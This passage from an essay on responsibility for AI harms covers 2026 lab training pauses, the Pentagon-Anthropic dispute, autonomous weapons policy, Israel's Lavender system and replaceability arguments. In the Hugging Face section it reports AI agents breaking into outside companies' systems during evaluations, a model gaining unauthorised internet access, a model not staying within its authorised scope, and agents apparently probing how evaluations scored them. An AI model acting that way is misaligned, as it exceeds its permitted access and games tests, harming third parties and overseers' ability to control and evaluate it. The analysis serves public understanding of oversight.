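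Many people saw Altman's removal as an attempt to slow OpenAI down. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the removal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The review also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to halt a dangerous project, but it does suggest that the board could fail if staff could continue the project at another company.

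### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, while it was in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a sensible rule for one company, because a leader can stop for a while without falling behind. But if every company adopted it, only the leader would ever pause.

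Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was responsible for containing its own agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly later reviewed the incident. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its own review that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

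OpenAI was negligent if its engineers should have recognised the warning signs in May, but the panel's account does not establish whether they should have. Pressure from rivals may have rushed the company, but only OpenAI could decide how closely to watch its own tests.

Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its evaluations and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

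### The pauses that followed

Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Between August and November, three companies held back training, testing or a release at least six times.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Sign of competitive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
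| August: OpenAI paused training that prepares models for release | The Hugging Face intrusion | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Little: GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, began rolling out on 3 September |
| August: Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Followed the discovery of its own incidents | Several weeks | No clear public evidence |
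| By September: Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | No clear public evidence |
| September: OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Until 1 October | No clear public evidence |
| September: OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI had released a version 6.2 by late November | Perhaps a month or two without a new flagship |
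| November: Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks, until January | Rivals released new models in the meantime |

Most of this information comes from the companies. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

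The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

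It is often unclear who inside the company made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to name the person who can stop a training run, and to say whether anyone has used or tested that power. The pauses show that the power exists, but when Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, he wrote only that "we" had decided on it (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

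### What the pauses cost

In the clearest claim of a competitive loss, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports his statement and describes it as defensive. If he is right, Anthropic began holding back a valuable model in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause.

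In the prospectus it filed in October, before listing its shares on 19 November, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. It also disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, but accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

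Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of that rise may have been unrelated, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Any real disadvantage to Anthropic would appear later, if its next model comes out after its rivals have moved ahead. In *AI #196*, his newsletter for late November, Mowshowitz mentions new models from OpenAI and Google.

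### What short pauses can show

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If its rivals continue, a laboratory with a three-month lead keeps half of that lead after a six-week pause but ends up three months behind after a six-month pause. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that a laboratory can stop for long enough to fix a particular problem without falling far behind, but they don't show that it could stop alone for a year.

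Safety may require extra time closer to a year than to six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Six weeks is about 6% to 12% of that one- to two-year period.

The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in part by ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year but made no progress for six weeks of it, it would still achieve about 77% more than in a year at its old speed (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77). In fact, smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according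 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Short pauses could, for another reason, understate how far a long one would set a laboratory back. If AI increasingly does AI research, a laboratory that falls behind may also improve more slowly, so that each lost month does more damage than the last. Anthropic says this process has begun. It still accepted a six-week delay, which suggests that its managers do not think every week is decisive.

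These pauses weaken the no-culprit claim. A laboratory that notices a serious fault in its monitoring and carries on can no longer say that no company in its position could stop for a month. The claim that one laboratory could not pause for a year or more has not been tested in a comparable way and remains plausible. The no-difference claim about such a pause also remains plausible, because the other laboratories could use the time to build the same systems.

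The companies created some of the pressure themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company needs revenue to pay for such commitments, which makes a long pause harder. But Anthropic chose to sign the agreements knowing about the risks of racing.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

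Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each laboratory would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

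Embedded evaluators could give laboratories evidence that a rival is keeping its word, which laboratories need when their best choice depends on what the rival does. Evaluators do not themselves slow anyone down, but they would answer the objection that nobody can check Anthropic's delay. Evaluators have since begun work at the company.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent laboratories from coordinating a pause. Rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if their aim is safety. Amodei asked governments to help arrange talks and grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Regulators and legislators could remove this legal obstacle, so they share responsibility if it remains.

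By November Amodei wanted a law, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") summarises his proposal. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. For now Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how far Amodei thinks his company can slow down alone.

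In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Amodei's offer to slow down almost worthless. Häggström compares the laboratories to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei would slow to about 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add only 84 days.

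Competition is only part of the reason Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he also thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful part more than he argues for it. Anthropic's delays are far too short if Amodei is wrong about safety. If he is right, they buy useful time, though much less than the year or two he hoped for.

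OpenAI's leaders also want collective limits. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, according to UA.News. OpenAI had also suggested that laboratories publish a measure of their progress in pretraining, which would make it easier to check whether they were keeping to an agreed pace.

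### What governments decided

The US government, unlike any laboratory, can bind every American developer at once. President Trump declined to do so, saying in September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. By then the heads of the largest laboratories had publicly warned that progress was too fast and that they could not slow it alone.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. If each company does better by racing whatever the others do, the signatories have a reason to break it. The accord is more likely to hold if each company wants to slow down as long as it trusts the others to do the same, because the auditors could help build that trust.

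Some states have gone further. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly require disclosure and do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

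### Does the rivalry with China leave a choice?

Some people think this race really does prevent the United States from slowing down. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. According to this doctrine, once AI can carry out AI research, whoever is ahead improves faster, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leading country could eventually build weapons that disarm all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom they quote, thought a lead of mere months could be decisive. On this view, a country that pauses for safety may never catch up.

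In a policy paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic made the related argument that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for AI. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

If so, the US government has some control over how much the rivalry constrains it. It could use chip restrictions to preserve its lead and use part of that lead for safety. *America First*, a commentary on the staff letter, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A lead of that size is several times longer than a single six-week delay, but if each new model added a full 90-day wait, the lead would run out after two to four models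 unless China slowed down too.

Critics say the United States is helping to create the race it fears. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn of a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself alarm the other, much as mobilisation did in 1914. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they consider that certainty implausible, and point out that a country's conduct affects its opponent's.

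Abiri disputes the idea that speed brings lasting security. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that disappears so quickly is a poor reason to give up safety rules. But the same figures can also worry people who oppose slowing down, because a rival only 2% behind could soon overtake a country that stopped.

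Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose rules that have little to do with the pace of dangerous research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI argued against restrictions on using copyrighted material because these would harm the United States in the race. The argument could still be right, but there is reason to distrust it when it comes from a company that would profit from fewer rules.

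The rivalry with China also explains little of the competition inside the United States. Each American laboratory would have a commercial reason to stay ahead of the others even if China had no AI industry. A federal law could slow them all by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. The rivalry justifies keeping that slowdown shorter than the American lead over China, but it does not justify leaving the laboratories with no limit at all.

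For a longer slowdown, the two governments would have to trust each other or find ways to check that the other was complying. Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely, and worries that a government might secretly break one. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, so similar inspections might not work. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but it does not limit what either of them builds.

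## Military and nuclear pressure: who sets the limits

Bob Work, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted in 2019, predicted that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their "machine speed" then put American forces at a disadvantage. His opinion bound nobody, but it is specific enough to compare with what officials have decided since.

### The American rule

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

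The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or make them depend on what other countries do. The department can develop one only if it passes a demanding review by senior officials or qualifies for an exemption. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", according to the think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, but people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department has never defined that phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

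The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version added a flowchart for the review and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials could still waive the review and that the policy did not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Did adversaries go first?

Five decisions shaped American policy on these weapons.

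| Decision | Who made it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: allow autonomous weapons after a review | Ash Carter, deputy defence secretary | To reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks |
| January 2023: revise the directive | Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary | To clarify the existing policy |
| August 2023: start Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years | Hicks | China had more ships, missiles and troops |
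| June 2026: speed up military AI and update the directive | President Trump | Competitors were deploying autonomous technology with little human oversight |
| September 2026: propose an Autonomous Warfare Command | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | The military bought new technology too slowly |

None of these reasons refers to an enemy weapon that chose its own targets and had put American forces at a disadvantage. Replicator came closest to being a response to a rival, but it was meant to counter China's advantage in numbers. "Autonomous" in that programme could also mean only that a drone steered itself.

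The best public evidence about an adversary concerns the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025 that waits over an area until it finds something to attack. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, it can select and strike targets without an operator. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but if it is right, Work's first condition was met. Earlier examples fit his prediction poorly. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in a way that some analysts considered autonomous, though its manufacturer disputes this. Israel, an American ally, had a drone by the early 1990s that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself.

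Trump's order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not show that the second condition was met. He wrote that competitors had kept deploying "sophisticated autonomous technologies", without naming any, and that the United States should maintain its technical superiority. A country that is still ahead does not have the disadvantage Work described. Trump gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

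The new command also responds to a problem at home, since its stated aim is to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

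Officials may have secret intelligence that would justify more urgency. They can also argue that a new weapon takes years to develop, so a country that waits for its enemy to use one first will start too late. That is a reasonable case for research, but preparing before an enemy acts is a different policy from the one Work described, because each side can then treat the other's preparations as a reason to continue its own, much as general staffs did before 1914.

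The United States may not have deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. Just Security found no reports that it had, though the department has not explicitly denied it. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Where that approval is the only safeguard, a change of policy would be enough to remove it. An official would have to make that change, and could not say that the technology had made it unavoidable.

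### Lavender and the limits officers set

Software can also change how an army chooses targets even when people still authorise every attack. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said that after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army had used it in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups.

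According to these officers, Lavender rated people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The army checked a sample, concluded that the system was right about 90% of the time and approved its wider use. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army also permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and in several cases more than 100 when the target was a senior commander.

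The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed each strike for excessive civilian harm. Anonymous testimony is hard to check, and the officers may not have known about every safeguard. But the military's written rules would not show how long officers spent on each name.

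If the officers are right, the software mainly made the work faster. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 working hours, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour a name. A 10% error rate across the list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and 20 seconds is too short to catch most such mistakes. Lavender made it possible to work through so many names, but people decided how carefully to check them.

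The limit on civilian deaths was a separate decision:

most civilian deaths permitted = number of strikes × limit per strike

If the limit is 5 expected civilian deaths per strike, a hundred strikes could be expected to kill up to 500 civilians and still comply. If the limit is 20, they could be expected to kill up to 2,000. Faster target selection can increase the number of strikes, but it cannot change the limit.

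Other reporting supports this distinction. One intelligence officer told The Guardian that the limit on civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants "went up and down" during the war and was once as low as five. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that military leaders had issued an order within hours of Hamas's attack that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars, the limit had rarely reached ten. The military told the newspaper that it had changed its rules but still followed the law.

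The claim that no one is to blame is weak here, even though Abraham's sources described constant pressure to produce more targets. That pressure came from their own commanders, who could have required longer checks or a lower limit on civilian deaths. The claim that restraint would have made no difference is even weaker, because a lower limit would have ruled out some strikes on family homes, and no rival army would have bombed those homes instead. Whether the strikes were war crimes depends on evidence about each attack.

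A limit on autonomous weapons would not have covered the bombing of a person whom an officer had approved as a target. Under the American definition, the officer's approval means the weapon is not autonomous, no matter how little the officer checked.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Defense Department tried to remove limits Anthropic had set on its AI model Claude, so that it could use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

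Talks collapsed in late February. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government more commonly applies to foreign adversaries. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them for department work. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws (OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026)).

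The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. The law applies only when there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms does not fit that description. She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported.

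On 25 September, a panel of the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. The law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever Anthropic's motive. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

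The Pentagon has a serious argument about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when an operation depends on it. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker one for punishing Anthropic. Lin noted in an interim ruling in March that "the Department of War could just stop using Claude" (Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*). Hegseth had stated in his formal determination of 3 March that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the appeals court's majority upheld his decision.

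Another supplier stepped in within hours of the break with Anthropic, when OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. Altman said it included the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the standard of "all lawful purposes", and its published terms ruled out autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits.

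A supplier can therefore refuse, but refusing can cost it money. Anthropic said the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue at risk, although it was still able to list its shares in November. As the no-difference claim would predict, the Pentagon still had AI after Anthropic refused. The refusal may nevertheless have influenced the terms OpenAI asked for. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it prevented any surveillance or any attack.

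The government then made it riskier for any supplier to set limits. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, which includes making sure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on. The law firm Crowell reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)). A supplier that now gives in is responding to an incentive that Trump created.

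Congress could settle who sets the limits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Lin's ruling but complained that legislators had left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies" (*Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026)). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. Systems would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, so legislators would also need to fund the safeguard.

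### Nuclear and cyber predictions

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, so countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose a country has ten hidden launchers, and an attacker can find and destroy each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − p¹⁰, which is 99.9% if p is 0.5, 65% if p is 0.9, and about 10% if p is 0.99. Better tracking therefore makes little difference until it is nearly perfect. But AI that combined data from many sensors might expose all the launchers at once, so their chances of survival would no longer be independent. A government that feared this might fire first in a crisis, even if it had never wanted a war.

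The cybersecurity dilemma, a term from the political scientist Ben Buchanan, describes a similar fear. A state may break into foreign networks only to get early warning of attacks. The country that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage, so it may retaliate or break into more networks itself. If AI makes such intrusions faster, officials will have less time to work out an intruder's purpose.

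Both are predictions. No one has traced a nuclear war or a comparable cyber catastrophe to either process, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves wrote that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen".

Governments have nevertheless made some relevant decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no inspections. The Senate committee's draft would forbid the American military from using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

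These measures address the danger that a machine might start a nuclear war. They do little about the fear of losing a second strike, because a frightened president who orders a launch is exercising human control. To reduce that fear, governments would have to limit the tracking systems or protect the launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1972, when they limited their missile defences, partly so that each could remain confident that it could retaliate. President George W. Bush withdrew from that treaty in 2002, so such protection also depends on later leaders.

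### Responsibility for a war that has not happened

Unlike Elaine Herzberg's death, a future nuclear war cannot be traced to particular decisions, because it has not happened. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies only to outcomes that have happened, so it cannot be used here. Nor can anyone ask what a safer decision would have prevented.

A duty to prevent the harm can be assigned in advance. It depends on who already has authority over a danger, what they know about it and what they could do without an unreasonable burden. The duty demands more of a president or a defence secretary than of the ordinary participants Iris Marion Young had in mind, who could fulfil it only by joining with others.

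Officials can also fail in this duty before any disaster. A drunk driver who hurts no one has still done wrong by taking the risk. Critics could likewise call a government reckless for deploying a system that threatened another country's second strike without considering how that country would react. They would need evidence of what the government's officials knew. A country cannot remove the whole danger alone, since its rival may build the same tracking system, but it can talk to that rival. It can also refuse to let software decide on a launch, whatever the rival does.

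## Does naming a decision maker refute the structural explanation?

In almost every case so far, some person or body with authority made a choice that added to the harm or the danger. Someone who favours the structural explanation can accept this and reply that naming the decision makers explains very little. On this view, people are in charge because they respond to the incentives, and if one of them refuses to make the harmful choice, a successor or a rival will make it.

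Suppose ten out of a hundred qualified candidates to run a company would launch a profitable but harmful product. If the board hires only from those ten, the company will launch it, even though the other ninety would have refused. A historian can name the chief executive who gave the order, but any of the other nine would have given it too. Competition can have the same effect even if boards don't select for willingness. If companies that refuse go bankrupt, only those whose managers agreed to launch will survive.

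This is often a good explanation. It shows reformers that dismissing the chief executive will achieve little if the board keeps hiring in the same way. But it doesn't make her innocent, since the board chose her because she was willing, and the board is responsible too. Lazar (2024) writes in *Automatic Authorities* that social structures give some people power over others, but that "all power is ultimately exercised by agents". This is partly a matter of definition, and he admits that theorists have argued for decades about whether structures themselves have power. When someone says that the incentives picked the executive, though, it is still worth asking who hired her and who designed the bonus.

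Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He may well have been right both that he would have been replaced and that this did not excuse him.

### How much harm one refusal prevents

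The effect of a refusal depends on replaceability, which can be put into numbers. Let s be a company's share of a harm, r the fraction of its activity that rivals take up if it stops, and h how harmful their version is compared with the company's own. Then

fall in total harm = s × (1 − r × h)

If a company that causes 30% of a harm stops, and equally harmful rivals take up 80% of its activity, total harm falls by 0.30 × (1 − 0.80) = 6%. The table shows the result for other values of r and h.

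| Activity that rivals take up | Rivals half as harmful | Rivals equally harmful | Rivals 50% more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls 30% | Falls 30% | Falls 30% |
| 50% | Falls 22.5% | Falls 15% | Falls 7.5% |
| 80% | Falls 18% | Falls 6% | Rises 6% |
| 100% | Falls 15% | No change | Rises 15% |

The result can be anything from a large benefit to a net loss, so a claim that "someone else would do it" means little without an estimate of how much they would do and how badly. Falk and colleagues report that Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made the argument in the last column to Parliament in October 2016. He said other Western countries would gladly supply arms to Saudi Arabia if Britain stopped, and with fewer scruples. He might have been right, but people who want to continue an activity have an obvious reason to overestimate how much others would do and how badly.

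The actual replacement rate varies from zero, for the crash in Tempe, to close to 100%, when OpenAI took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon.

Even a 6% fall can matter. If the harm is 10,000 injuries a year, the company's refusal prevents 600 of them. The 6% measures the effect of refusing, not the harm the company causes by carrying on. A company that carries on still causes 3,000 injuries, just as the arsonist in the thunderstorm started a fire that would have happened anyway.

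### Glover's chemical weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagines a scientist who wishes his country did no research on chemical weapons but takes a job in it because someone else would do the work if he didn't. Glover observes that if this excuse is good enough, it also covers a hired killer or the operator of a Nazi gas chamber, since someone will always take such a job.

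Most people reject the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes the difficulty for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and so seem unable to condemn an act that changes nothing, even if many such acts together have terrible results.

Glover separates the scientist's excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of any one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the noticeable harm. This counters a company's excuse that its share of the harm is tiny, but not the excuse of the scientist, whose refusal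 would not reduce the amount of research at all.

Glover considers the side effects of the scientist refusing the job. The scientist could look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not bother to do. If he refuses on principle, he makes weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These small effects can also build on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

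Glover admits that side effects don't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and little hope of other work might do more good by taking the job. That exception applies much better to a junior employee with no savings than to the chief executive of a large company, whose refusal would make the news.

A refusal by someone prominent can matter in several ways that the simple calculation leaves out:

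- **Delay.** Suppose rivals need two years to build up steadily to 80% of the company's old activity. On average they take up 40% during that time, so total harm is 18% lower for two years before settling at 6% lower. Google's decision to withhold face search may have bought this kind of delay, even though Clearview and others later sold it.
- **Example.** When Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.
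- **Regulation.** Suppose a law that would halve the remaining harm had no chance before the refusal and has a one-in-ten chance afterwards. The expected fall in harm then rises from 6% to 10.7%.

But a refusal can also backfire. After Anthropic held out against the Pentagon, President Trump made it riskier for other suppliers to set limits.

Some people would refuse whatever the effects. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's idea that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover is sceptical, because a person who avoids doing wrong himself may leave others to suffer the consequences. He discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who can save nineteen of twenty captives from soldiers by shooting one himself. Glover thinks someone who could not bring himself to shoot would show an admirable trait but still make the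 wrong choice.

Glover's distinction between judging an act and judging a person is also useful when an executive's refusal would have achieved nothing. Going ahead may then have done no extra harm, but it doesn't follow that she behaved well, especially if she did it for the money and never tried to find out whether refusing would help.

### What people do when they expect others to do it anyway

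Falk and colleagues tested how this kind of reasoning affects behaviour in 252 participants, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a laboratory mouse gassed, or receive nothing and let it live. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money received €10, but one such choice killed all eight mice. Nobody knew what the others in their group had chosen.

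Alone, 46.0% took the money. In groups, 58.6% did. At least one person in each of the 16 groups took it, so all the groups' mice died. (The mice were surplus animals that laboratories commonly gas anyway, which the participants learned afterwards.)

A simple model explains the difference. Let p be the probability that the other seven all refuse, so that one's own choice decides whether the mice live. Let c be how bad their deaths seem, measured in units of how good it is to have €10. Someone who cares only about results refuses when

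p × c > 1

A participant deciding alone has p = 1, so she refuses if the death matters more to her than the money. If she is in a group and thinks there is a 25% chance that the others will all refuse, she refuses only if the deaths matter more than four times as much to her as the money.

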